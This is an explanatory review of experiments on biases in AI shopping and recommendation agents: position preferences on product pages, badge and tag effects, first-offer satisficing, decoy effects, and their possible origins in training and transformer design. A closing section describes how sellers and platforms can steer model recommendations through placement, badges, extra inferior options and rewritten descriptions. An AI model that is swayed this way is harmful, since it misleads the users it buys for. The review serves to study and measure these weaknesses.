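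The researchers generated 500 random pages for each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. On every page they shuffled the listings and altered the prices, ratings and review counts. They tagged between one and four listings as "Sponsored" and one as "Overall Pick", the shop's own recommendation, and added a notice to another listing that only a few were left. Because these changes were random, good products were no more likely than bad ones to be at the top, so any advantage of the top row must come from its position. The main results cover three 2025 models without extended reasoning: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

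### The conditional logit model

To separate the influences, Allouah and colleagues fitted a conditional logit model, which gives every product on a page a score and converts the eight scores into probabilities:

*V*ⱼ = row + column + tags + *b*₁ ln(priceⱼ) + *b*₂ ratingⱼ + *b*₃ ln(reviewsⱼ) + *θ*ⱼ

P(*j*) = exp(*V*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*V*ₖ)

The row term is a bonus for being in the top row instead of the bottom one. The column term is a bonus or penalty for being in the first, second or third column instead of the fourth, so a product in the bottom-right corner gets zero for position. Each tag adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Price and reviews enter as logarithms, so doubling the price has the same effect for toothpaste as for a washing machine. The last term, *θ*ⱼ, covers everything about a product that stays the same from page to page, such as its brand and picture. The fitting procedure finds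 the values that make the agent's actual choices most likely.

For GPT-4.1, the top row was worth 1.045, the first column 1.122, the second 0.019 and the third −0.013. If all eight products are identical, only position affects the choice. The top-left product has a weight of exp(1.045 + 1.122) = 8.73. The one below it has 3.07, the other three in the top row have about 2.8 to 2.9 each, and the other three in the bottom row have about 1 each. The weights add up to 23.36, so GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left product 8.73 / 23.36 = 37% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

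The 37% figure is a prediction from the fitted model, which assumes that the row and column bonuses add up. The model also assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so it cannot represent an attraction or compromise effect. If the agents showed such effects on these pages, the estimates would average over them.

### Different models, different columns

The same calculation with each model's coefficients gives the following shares for eight identical products.

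| Model and row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, top | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1, bottom | 13% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, top | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bottom | 3% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bottom | 9% | 6% | 14% | 12% |

GPT-4.1, Claude and Gemini all favoured the top row, but they favoured different columns. GPT-4.1 chose products in the top-left corner most often. Claude chose them slightly less often than chance and favoured the two middle columns, while Gemini tended to choose products further to the right. Putting a shop's best product in the top-left corner would therefore help GPT-4.1's users find it, but not Claude's.

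The coefficients also convert a place into money. Raising a price by a factor *λ* lowers the score by |*b*₁| ln *λ*, which cancels the row bonus when

*λ* = exp(row bonus / |*b*₁|)

For GPT-4.1, *b*₁ was −1.612, so *λ* = exp(1.045 / 1.612) = 1.91. This means a product could cost 91% more in the top row than in the bottom row and sell equally well. This price difference was 113% for Claude and 17% for Gemini.

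These figures are much larger than those of Buecheler and colleagues, who found that first place offset a price difference of only 1–3% in the models that react most to price. Their position test used two products that differed only in price, which made price decisive. Products on an ACES page also differ in brand, rating and reviews, so price has less influence on the choice. A 91% rise is also bigger than nearly all of the random price changes in the ACES experiment, so the ACES figures are better evidence that position matters than of how large a price difference it offsets. Position also seems to matter more when the options differ less. In the cue experiments of Buecheler and colleagues, the shopping agent took the first of two products in 56% of 14,976 trials, but in about 65% of those where the seller's added sentence was worth less than 3% of the price.

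Tags also affected the models' choices. For a product that each model would otherwise choose 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" tag raised that share to 20% for GPT-4.1, 24% for Claude and 43% for Gemini, while a "Sponsored" tag lowered it to between 8% and 9%. Advertising can still help a product, because it usually buys a better position. With GPT-4.1's coefficients, moving a product from the bottom row to the top and adding the "Sponsored" tag would raise its share from 10% to about 20%. An extra 0.1 in the average rating has about the same effect.

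### New versions, plain lists and instructions

While Allouah and colleagues were writing their paper, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with the final Gemini 2.5 Flash. Placement in the top row had slightly reduced a product's odds of being chosen, multiplying them by 0.93 (a coefficient of −0.071). After the update, it multiplied them by 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.586). The update also moved sales between products whose listings had not changed. One Fitbit watch's share fell by about 25 percentage points, and the most popular brands of office lamp and toilet paper changed.

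Between August and September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash's top-row coefficient rose from 0.344 to 0.659 in the same experiment, even though the model's name stayed the same. The coefficients for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 hardly moved. Any estimate of an agent's position preference may therefore be out of date within weeks, which is a problem for market simulations that assume a fixed position effect, such as the one in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026).

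In a later poster, also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues include Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. They report that position effects differ between models but give no coefficients, so readers cannot tell whether the effects have shrunk. In 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still preferred the first option in the simpler test by Buecheler and colleagues.

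The position effect also appears without screenshots. Allouah and colleagues replaced the page with a plain list of data on eight products, which is closer to what an agent would receive directly from a shop. Their coefficients imply that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the first of eight identical products 30% of the time and the last 4%, compared with 27% and 9% for GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third product, at 22%, and no other position differed significantly from the last, but it was tested on only a fifth as many lists. Claude had favoured the middle columns on the page, but in the list its preference fell almost steadily from the first product to the last.

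The tags mattered even more in the list. "Overall Pick" raised a product's share from 10% to between 56% and 73%, and "Sponsored" cut it to 1.8% for GPT-4.1. The agent explained its reasoning before choosing on the page, but in the list it named the product first and then gave a brief reason. The position effect appeared both ways, so asking for an explanation first did not prevent it.

Telling agents to ignore position did not eliminate its effects. Allouah and colleagues instructed them to judge products only by their descriptions, prices, ratings, reviews and tags. They report no significant change in the position effects for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and a partial reduction for Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, their table suggests that Claude improved a little, because its top-row coefficient fell from 1.250 to 1.039, a drop of more than three standard errors. For Claude, being in the top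 row still multiplied a product's odds by 2.8, compared with 3.5 before the instruction.

Adding that the user was price-sensitive had a larger effect. Price became three to six times as influential, and the top-row coefficient fell to about 0.6 for Claude and GPT-4.1. Moving up a row was now worth only about 7% of the price for GPT-4.1 and 11% for Claude, which brings the ACES results much closer to those of Buecheler and colleagues. In the plain list, GPT-4.1 lost its preference for the first product altogether. Gemini ended up with a slight preference for the bottom row.

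### When one product is plainly best

Most ACES pages have no clearly correct choice. Allouah and colleagues therefore made pages whose listings differed in only one respect, such as one product costing slightly less than seven otherwise identical ones. The cheaper product dominates the rest, so choosing any other is a mistake. An agent that picked at random would be wrong 87.5% of the time.

| Model | Misses a product that is 1% cheaper | Misses one that is 10% cheaper | Misses one with a rating 0.1 higher |
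|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The newer models generally did better, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 missed the higher rating only 6.7% of the time, far less often than its successor. Some agents explained their choices as if all eight products were identical, which suggests they had misread the screenshot. In other explanations, agents noticed the better offer but rejected it, calling the lower price a display error or preferring the "standard" one. Missing a 1% discount costs a shopper almost nothing, but an agent that rejects a small discount for these reasons could also reject a larger one.

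The newer models nearly always complied when the prompt specified a budget, a colour or a brand. The worst of them, Claude Sonnet 4, picked the wrong colour in 3.8% of trials.

These pages would also allow a direct test of position effects. The seven inferior listings are identical, so if an agent's mistaken choices cluster in certain positions, position must be the cause, and no statistical model is needed to show it. Allouah and colleagues report how often the agents chose an inferior listing, but not the positions of the listings they chose.

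### Rewriting a title

A seller usually cannot choose where a product appears on the page but can change its title. Allouah and colleagues first had the agents shop on 200 pages per category that differed only in product positions. They then picked one product at random from those that had sold, gave GPT-4.1 a screenshot, the product's features and the competitors' sales figures, and asked it to write a more appealing title without inventing features. The agents then shopped again on pages with the same arrangements.

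The new title raised the product's share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the gain came from a quarter of the 24 combinations of category and buyer, where the new title added between 9 and 24 points. It made no significant difference in the rest. A maker of desk pads gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 from a title that moved the size, the material and the words "Non-Slip Waterproof" closer to the front. The same title added 2 points with Gemini, which was not a significant difference.

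For comparison, moving up a row in any of the last three columns adds about 8 points with GPT-4.1 when all the products are identical. The experiment let only one seller revise a title, and only once. The gains could be smaller if every seller revised its title, or larger if one seller kept trying new titles.

### Two browser tabs and thirty people

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested the effect of the order in which an agent visits pages. Their system, ABxLab, alters web pages before the agent receives them. In more than 80,000 trials with 17 models, the agent had two product pages open in separate browser tabs and had to add the better product to the cart. It read the pages as text, wrote down its reasoning and notes at each step, and could switch between tabs. In many trials, ABxLab also added a sentence to one page, such as "This product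 is a best seller!"

The original experiment used 50 pairs of products from the same category with similar ratings and prices. In a second version, the two products in each pair had the same rating. A third version used the pairs from the second and also made the two prices in each pair equal. The table gives the advantage, in percentage points, of the product the agent viewed first.

| Chooser | Original pairs | Same rating | Same rating and price |
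|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8† | +92.0† | +92.7† |
| GPT-5 | +16.7† | −2.1 | −5.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | +7.7 | −6.2† | −13.6† |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.2 | −25.6† | −17.9† |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | −10.5† | −47.4† |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | −38.3† | −23.5† |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35.4† | −53.6† | −42.7† |
| People | +4.0 | – | – |

† Statistically significant at the 5% level.

With two products, an advantage of −47.4 points means Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the first page about 26% of the time and the second about 74%. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the first page about 96% of the time, whatever the products were.

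In the original experiment, order had a significant effect on only four of the 17 models. When ratings were equal, it had a significant effect on 13, and all of these except GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the product they viewed second. The studies of longer lists in the previous section left it unclear whether order matters more when candidates are hard to tell apart. ABxLab provides better evidence because the second and third versions of its experiment used the same pairs. Making the prices equal strengthened the order effect in 14 of the 17 models but weakened it in Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1.

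It is less clear that the order itself is the cause. The product that the agent viewed first was always in the right-hand tab, so the results could reflect a preference for either the second page or the left tab. The instructions also told the agents to avoid unnecessary actions. After reading the second page, an agent must switch back to buy the first product, so choosing the second saves a step if the two look equally good. Sending the agent to a neutral third page before it decides would remove this advantage.

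Cherep and colleagues also asked 30 people to make 50 choices each from the original pairs. Order had an effect of 4 percentage points, a higher rating 5 and a lower price 9.4, none of them significant. The added sentences had a significant effect of 9.9 points. The researchers conclude that agents are more easily swayed than people by every factor they measured.

Their data support this for ratings, where 15 of the models showed effects of more than 20 points and o4 Mini reached 81, but much less for order. People took part only in the original version, in which neither they nor 13 of the models showed a significant order effect, and four models had an estimate closer to zero than the human one. The large order effects appeared in the versions with equal ratings, which were not tested on people. A strong response to ratings is also not obviously a bias. An agent that knows nothing about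 its user has good reason to choose the better-rated product, whereas people may care more about a lamp's look or a camera's features.

In a smaller experiment, six of the models chose among three products at a time. All six chose the first product in the list less often than the others, and the effect was significant for all but Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 had a gap of 31 points, which means that the first product got about 13% of its choices and the other two about 44% each. The first product in the list may not have been the first that the agents viewed, so this result does not settle what causes the effect in pairs.

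### The first offer to arrive

In a market where both sides use agents, order can also mean order in time. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated such a market at Microsoft. A customer's agent searches for a restaurant or a contractor and messages some of the businesses. Those businesses' agents reply, and a reply can include an offer with items and a price. The customer's agent then pays for one of the offers.

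When the search results listed three identical businesses, the stronger models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the third 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors. GPT-4.1's even choices are compatible with its strong preference for the top left in ACES, because a search result in this market only helps an agent decide whom to contact. The agent buys after a conversation, when it has more to go on than position.

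The models strongly favored the first offer they received. Every model took it between 60% and 100% of the time, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took it in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, but in the weakest case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, the model chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. Those percentages match 9 and 2 choices out of 15. If the samples were that small, the ratios are rough, especially where the third offer was almost never chosen.

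This differs from a position effect on a page, where the agent has all the options in front of it. An agent that pays for the first acceptable offer has a choice set of one at that moment, and the later offers never enter the comparison. Bansal and colleagues call this satisficing, which means settling for the first option that is good enough. It costs the customer nothing when all the offers are equally good. It is expensive when the first one does not meet the customer's needs, as their measure of the customer's benefit shows:

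benefit = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice the average price of the items. For a meal that costs $20 on average, the value is $40. A customer who wants outdoor seating and pays $20 for the meal gains $20 if the restaurant has it and loses $20 if it doesn't.

Longer search results made this outcome worse. When the customer's agent received 100 results instead of three, the total benefit to customers in the restaurant market fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses, so they gained little from the wider choice. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list leads an agent to contact more unsuitable businesses, one of which may be the first to make an offer. Holding back all offers until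 a deadline would test this explanation, because a business could no longer win just by replying first.

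## Whether the effects come from human data

Language models may have picked up attraction, compromise and position effects from people, who show all three and wrote the text the models learn from. Other explanations are possible, and each leads to different predictions.

| Explanation | Source of the effect | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Human choices in the training text, and reports of experiments on them | Base models already show the effects, under the same conditions as people |
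| Instruction tuning | Further training on example answers and human ratings | Tuned models show the effects and base models do not, and different tuning data give different effects |
| General comparison habits | Any training that rewards comparing quantities | The effects appear even in choosers that never encountered a human choice |
| Sequence processing | The way the network combines words in order | Some places in a list have an advantage, whatever option is there |

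These explanations can combine. For example, instruction tuning might bring out a tendency that a model had already learned from human text. Sequence processing alone explains the attraction effect poorly, because the effect depends on which option dominates the decoy and not just on the decoy's position.

A resemblance to people doesn't settle whether the effects come from human data. Valkanova and Yordanov note that a candidate worse than both others had little influence on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as in experiments with people. Imitating people would produce this result, but so would almost any habit of comparing options with each other. A model may also be recalling a published experiment, as GPT-4.1 apparently did with the organ donation problem. On newly written problems, the same model's digital twins showed no attraction effect, although the people they represented did, so training on human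 text does not guarantee the effect.

### Before and after instruction tuning

Itzhak and colleagues compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with tuned versions of the same models. Each question offered a choice of frying pans, phones, cars or properties, at realistic US prices from about $10 to $500,000. The decoy differed from the target by 25% or 50% in price, 10 to 20 points in quality, or both. With four wordings per product and every order of the options, there were 432 questions with two options and 5,184 with three.

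The table gives the bias scores when the target was the more expensive product of the pair and when it was the cheaper one. The last column is calculated from these two scores and explained below.

| Model | Type | Score, expensive target | Score, cheaper target | Target's average share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | Base | −0.15† | −0.17† | 34% |
| DaVinci-002 | Tuned | −0.13† | −0.08† | 40% |
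| DaVinci-003 | Tuned, also on human ratings | −0.02 | 0.08‡ | 53% |
| T5 | Base | 0.02 | −0.15† | 44% |
| Flan-T5 | Tuned | −0.18† | 0.20† | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | Base | 0.03 | −0.05† | 49% |
| Mistral-Instruct | Tuned | 0.24‡ | −0.03‡ | 61% |
| GPT-4 | Tuned | 0.38† | 0.05 | 72% |

† Statistically significant at the 5% level. ‡ Significant for some products only.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces biases or amplifies existing ones. Their separate scores for the decoy effect only partly support this. In eight comparisons between a base model and a tuned one, counting DaVinci twice, the score rose significantly in five, fell in one and did not change significantly in two. Five of the eight tuned scores are still negative, which means that the decoy did not make the model choose the target more often.

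A model's taste for expensive or cheap products affects both scores, but in opposite directions. Without a decoy, the shares of the two products add up to one, so adding the two scores cancels the taste out:

target's average share with decoy = (1 + score for expensive target + score for cheaper target) / 2

This assumes that both scores start from the same pairs and that every answer names one of the products. Under regularity, the average can be at most 50%, as in the design with two sets of three described earlier.

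Every tuned model has a higher average share than its base version, which supports the paper's claim better than the separate scores do. But the increase is not always an attraction effect. The base GPT-3 model picked the last option almost every time, and that alone produces an average share of about 33% (the case behind the score of −1/6). DaVinci-003 is only just above 50%, so most of the increase in that family comes from the tuned model choosing by content instead of position. Only Mistral-Instruct and GPT-4 are well above 50%, and OpenAI has not released a base version of GPT-4 for comparison.

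Flan-T5's score of 0.20 is also ambiguous. The model nearly always chose the more expensive product when there was no decoy, so the cheaper product's share rose from about zero to about 20% when it dominated the decoy. That violates regularity, but adding a third option may have just made the model's answers more erratic. Choosing at random among the three options in 60% of the questions would also give the cheaper product 20%. The decoy's share would help distinguish the two explanations.

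The method may have added to the differences, because the tuned models wrote their answers while the researchers scored the base models by likelihood. The base models' scores mostly stayed low even when the prompt included worked examples, so an unfamiliar format is probably not the main reason for the differences. The tuning also differed between families. Flan-T5 was tuned on a collection of language tasks, while the tuning data for Mistral-Instruct and the OpenAI models is largely unknown.

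The other two biases in the study support the general claim better. One is the certainty effect, a preference for a sure gain over a risky one with a higher average payoff. Its score was 0.00 for DaVinci and 0.67 for DaVinci-003, and in Mistral it rose from 0.03 to 0.29 with tuning. The other is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Its score for valid arguments rose from −0.03 in T5 to 0.50 in Flan-T5.

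### What a low score in a base model means

A base model can have a tendency that barely shows in its answers. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an internal signal for incentives in the base version of Qwen2.5. The signal had little influence on the model's choices in normal use, but amplifying it changed them. The effect was 0.055 on the study's scale, compared with 0.421 in the tuned version.

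*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. The study measured the influence of attention heads, the parts of a network that pass information between words. The strongest heads in the later layers had almost the same effect before and after tuning (0.117 and 0.118). In the earlier layers, the tuned model's ten strongest heads had more than twice their effect in the base model (0.116 against 0.051). Neither study tested decoys, but both show how tuning can strengthen something already present in the base model.

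If tuning taught models to choose as people do, tuned models should also be better at predicting people's answers. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for this, found that the best models overall were tuned, but that tuning made predictions worse on questions where people disagree, because it concentrates probability on fewer answers. Decoy tests use such questions, since their products are meant to divide people.

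### Exchanging the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the influence of tuning from that of pretraining, the training on text that produces a base model. They tuned two open base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instruction data, a procedure they call cross-tuning. Tulu-2 consists of conversations and is normally used for OLMo, while Flan consists of short tasks and is normally used for T5.

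They repeated every combination with three random seeds, which change the order of the training examples and some of the starting values, giving 12 tuned models. Models tuned on the same instruction data should have similar biases if the biases come from that data, while models with the same base should have similar biases if they come from pretraining.

The researchers measured 32 biases in each model and treated the scores as coordinates, so that models with similar biases lie close together. Two models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average, compared with 1.33 for models with different bases, a difference of 11%. Models tuned on the same data were only about 4% closer than models tuned on different data. Belief bias on valid arguments is a clear example:

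| Base model | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5-11B | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The average scores stayed negative for OLMo and positive for T5, whichever data the researchers used. Six models that other developers had tuned from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B also grouped by base model.

The models' biases do group by base model, but only loosely. On a scale where 1 means completely separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Individual biases also varied a great deal with the random seed. The endowment effect, which is valuing something more because one owns it, measured 0.34, −0.37 and −0.51 in three versions of T5 tuned on the same data. This is a reason for caution about the 2023 decoy scores, since each comes from a single tuned version.

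The 32 biases did not include the decoy effect, the compromise effect or position effects. The researchers reused the certainty effect and belief bias from the 2023 study but left out the decoy effect. Applying their result to decoys is therefore an extrapolation, and it is uncertain because individual biases varied widely.

Even the biases that the study traces to pretraining may not come from human data, because OLMo and T5 differ in network design as well as in the text they learned from. A bias that follows the base model could come from imitation, from general comparison habits or from the way the network processes sequences. The result is mainly evidence against the idea that the choice of instruction data determines a model's biases. It is compatible with the 2023 study if pretraining largely sets the direction of a bias and tuning makes it visible.

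### Similar choices, different weights

A model could copy what people choose without weighing price and quality as they do. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested this with context effects in a wider sense, where the text around the options changes and not the options themselves. They started from a theory of human choice in which a buyer values each product as

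value = *a* × quality − *b* × price

According to the theory, the situation determines the weights *a* and *b*. A person buying jam in a farm shop sees the purchase as a treat and gives more weight to quality. In a convenience store, the same person sees it as routine and gives more weight to price.

The experiment covered 100 types of product. For each type, the models saw pairs of a standard and a premium version, in both orders. A sentence before the question presented the purchase as either a pleasure or a practical matter. For example, the buyer had just earned a small reward rather than making an ordinary purchase, or was paying with a gift card rather than from a checking account. Most of the 140,000 trials also varied the premium version's price or quality, so that the researchers could estimate how much weight the models gave to price and to quality.

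All 12 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, chose the premium version more often when the purchase was for pleasure. On average, they were more than twice as likely to choose it. Earlier studies found an effect in the same direction in people.

The weights on price and quality matched the human pattern much less well. The theory predicts that presenting a purchase as a pleasure makes a buyer less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Sun and colleagues could test this in ten of the models, with five kinds of cue each. Both changes went in the predicted direction in 26% of these combinations, one did in 62%, and neither did in 12%. Deciding each direction by coin toss would be expected to give 25%, 50% and 25%. Of the individual changes, 57% went in the predicted direction, but the two occurred together about as often as they would by chance.

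The models responded to price and quality. Doubling the premium version's price relative to the standard version's made them choose it 15 percentage points less often on average, and doubling its relative quality made them choose it 44 points more often. How well they matched people depended on the cue. When the cue described the shopping site, six of the ten models changed the weights they gave to both price and quality as people do, but none did when it described the reason for the purchase. In a further test with four Qwen 3 models, written reasoning brought all four closer to the human pattern only when the cue practically told them how to think about the purchase.

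Sun and colleagues conclude that the models' decision mechanisms are distinct from human ones. Their results are evidence against the idea that models reproduce the process behind human choices, but a model could still have learned the choices themselves from human text, such as many descriptions of people buying something nicer as a treat. Also, no people answered the same questions, so the human side of the comparison comes from a theory and earlier studies.

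Unlike decoys, the cues give the model information about what the buyer wants, so an assistant that suggests the better jam to someone looking for a treat may simply be helpful. The same method could still test decoys, by checking whether adding one makes a model give more weight to the attribute on which the target beats its competitor. That shift is one of the changes psychologists have proposed to explain the effect in people.

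### Choosers that learned nothing from people

Some animals also show the attraction effect. *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites an experiment with 80 female frogs, which choose mates by their calls. With only two males to choose from, the frogs favoured the faster call over the longer and deeper one by 65% to 35%. The study found a decoy effect when a third male was added. Frogs cannot have learned the effect from human writing, and an effect shared by frogs, people and language models may have a simple cause, such as judging each option relative to the others.

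Simple rules can produce the decoy effect without any information about human choices. The range-scaling and rank-adding rules described earlier, for example, both favour the target when a decoy is present. A model might learn similar rules from training on arithmetic, rankings or product comparisons.

*Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) provides some indirect evidence that the effects could arise without human data. The researchers trained a small model, with about 10 million parameters, only on computer-generated arithmetic. Its vocabulary of 320 tokens consisted of whole numbers up to 300, mathematical symbols and special markers. The model nevertheless helped to predict how people choose between gambles, and between smaller payments soon and larger ones later. This shows that a model can resemble human choosers in some respects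 without reading about their choices. The study did not test decoys, so it is unknown whether training on arithmetic alone would produce an attraction effect.

### How the network favours some places

Position effects have a more specific explanation. Current language models are transformers, networks that process a prompt in layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each word's representation with information from other words. In most language models, a restriction called the causal mask limits attention to the word itself and earlier words.

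Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, show that this restriction favours the beginning of a prompt. An early word influences the answer both directly and through every later word that has absorbed some of its information. This advantage grows with each layer. They prove that, under certain assumptions and with attention alone, the first word's share of the influence approaches 100% as the number of layers increases.

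Real models do not end up that way. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain the difference by residual connections, which carry each word's existing representation forward and add the result of attention to it. They describe one layer as

new representation = (1 − *λ*) × old representation + *λ* × mixture from attention

where *λ* is the weight of attention. A prompt of three words is enough to show the effect. Suppose that each word divides its attention equally between itself and all earlier words, and that the model predicts its answer from the last word. The table gives the influence of the first, second and third words on that prediction.

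| Layers | Attention only (*λ* = 1) | Half carried forward (*λ* = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 17%, 17%, 67% |
| 2 | 61%, 28%, 11% | 32%, 24%, 44% |
| 3 | 79%, 18%, 4% | 45%, 25%, 30% |

With attention alone, the first word soon dominates. When each layer carries half of the old representation forward (*λ* = 1/2), the first and last words both have more influence than the middle one after two or three layers. This U-shape resembles the way language models often make poor use of information in the middle of a long text. If *λ* stays at 1/2, the U-shape disappears at the fourth layer, where the last word falls behind the middle one. The first word eventually dominates, though more slowly than with attention alone. Herasimchyk and colleagues therefore estimate a separate *λ* for each layer of a real model.

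The way a model encodes position also matters. One method, ALiBi, lowers the attention score between two words by *m* times the distance between them, which favours recent words. Wu and colleagues calculate that, with *t* layers, the most influential word is then about

*t* / (e^*m* − 1)

places back. With 24 layers, this is about 37 places for *m* = 0.5 and 228 places for *m* = 0.1. More layers therefore shift the influence towards the beginning, and a stronger distance penalty shifts it towards the end. Rotary encoding, another widely used method, has a weaker pull towards recent words.

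Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their theory's predictions with the measured influence of words in 30 combinations of models and text collections. The average gap between the predicted and measured patterns was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the theory that includes only attention.

Position bias can arise without human data. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find a matching item among eight, with the right item equally likely to be in any position. The networks still favoured early items, and more strongly when they had more layers. But training data can change this pattern. When the right item was always first or last during training, networks with position encoding were most accurate at the two ends and less accurate in the middle. Human writing may have a similar effect, since people often put important points at the beginning or the end.

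These studies explain how much influence a word has, but not how likely a model is to choose a product, because a product's description can have a strong influence and still count against it. Network design also cannot easily explain why models favor different positions, as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did with the columns of the ACES shopping page. Those differences probably depend on training as well.

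### People and models with the same list

If models had learned position effects from people, they should favour the same positions in the same situations. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, compared how 13 models and people chose from a long list. Each model played 1,440 listeners with different ages, countries and musical tastes. Each listener saw 48 unfamiliar song titles in random order and picked four whose lyrics it wanted to read. The human data came from Music Lab, an experiment published in 2006, in which people chose from 48 unfamiliar songs and could listen to them.

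Most of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, picked songs from every part of the list about equally often. GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B modestly preferred early titles, and people preferred them much more strongly. Hashemi and colleagues suggest that people are less able to take in all 48 titles, so many of them probably stop before they reach the end.

This seems to contradict ABxLab, in which order had no significant effect on people but a large effect on many models. The tasks explain much of the difference. ABxLab offered only two products, so a person could easily look at both. In a list of 48, position partly determines what a person looks at. A model receives the whole list in either case, so its position effects must arise when it compares the options.

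Neither comparison is exact. The people in Music Lab could listen to the songs and chose how many to try, about 3.7 on average, whereas the models read only titles and always had to pick four. The songs were different too, and the models had instructions about their musical tastes, which gave them a reason to look for particular titles. The herding study is therefore better evidence that people favour the top of a long list than that models are generally less sensitive to position. ABxLab gave people and models the same products, but its human data cover only 30 participants and the original pairs.

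The same study found that the models reacted less than people to a song's place in the list but more to the number of earlier listeners shown as recommending it. When the songs were listed in random order with these numbers, the models' recommendations moved about nine times as far from their independent choices as people's did, by the study's measure.

We would not expect this combination if models were imitating people. A model also has little chance to learn people's position effects from ordinary text, because someone who writes about buying a lamp rarely mentions where it appeared in the search results.

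## Steering AI recommendations with decoys and placement

Sellers, platforms and job applicants each control a different part of the choice set a model receives. A seller writes its own product descriptions and can add listings. A platform decides which products appear, in what order and with which badges. A job applicant could submit a second, weaker application. The table shows what kind of evidence there is that each of these actions can steer a model's choice.

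| Means | Who controls it | Experiments with language models | Simulations | Live markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of a description | Seller | Yes | Yes | Etsy listings have changed, cause unknown |
| An extra, inferior option | Seller or platform | Yes, with invented products and candidates | Yes, as an assumed bonus | Human buyers only |
| Order and badges | Platform | Yes, in mock shops | Yes | Human buyers only |
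| A second, weaker application | Applicant | Only with a weaker rival candidate | No | No |

### Rewriting a description

In *Bias Beware*, Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025) tested whether common marketing language makes a model recommend a product more often. They gave each model a list of ten invented coffee machines, cameras or books in random order, with an open request for suggestions. The models were Llama 3 in three sizes, Mistral Large 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote one product's description to include a marketing cue and paraphrased the other nine so that the altered one would not stand out. The researchers ran every test 100 times and recorded how often the model recommended the product with the cue, and at what rank.

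The table gives the change in how often the models recommended the product, in percentage points, from the lowest model average to the highest.

| Cue in the description | Coffee machines | Cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Popular with customers | +10 to +20 | +14 to +22 |
| Discounted from a higher price | +10 to +37 | +18 to +22 |
| Only a few left | −22 to −14 | −23 to −17 |
| For selected customers only | −30 to −24 | −46 to −16 |
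| Trusted by experts | −20 to +15 | −13 to +20 |
| Rivals at this price offer less | −3 to +16 | −19 to +13 |

Claims that a product was popular or discounted led models to recommend it more often, while claims that it was scarce or exclusive led them to recommend it less. But the averages include only products whose recommendation rate changed significantly, which makes the cues look stronger than they usually are. For example, the largest Llama model's 20-point gain from popularity is the average for only three of the ten coffee machines. If the other seven did not change, the average gain across all ten was 6 points.

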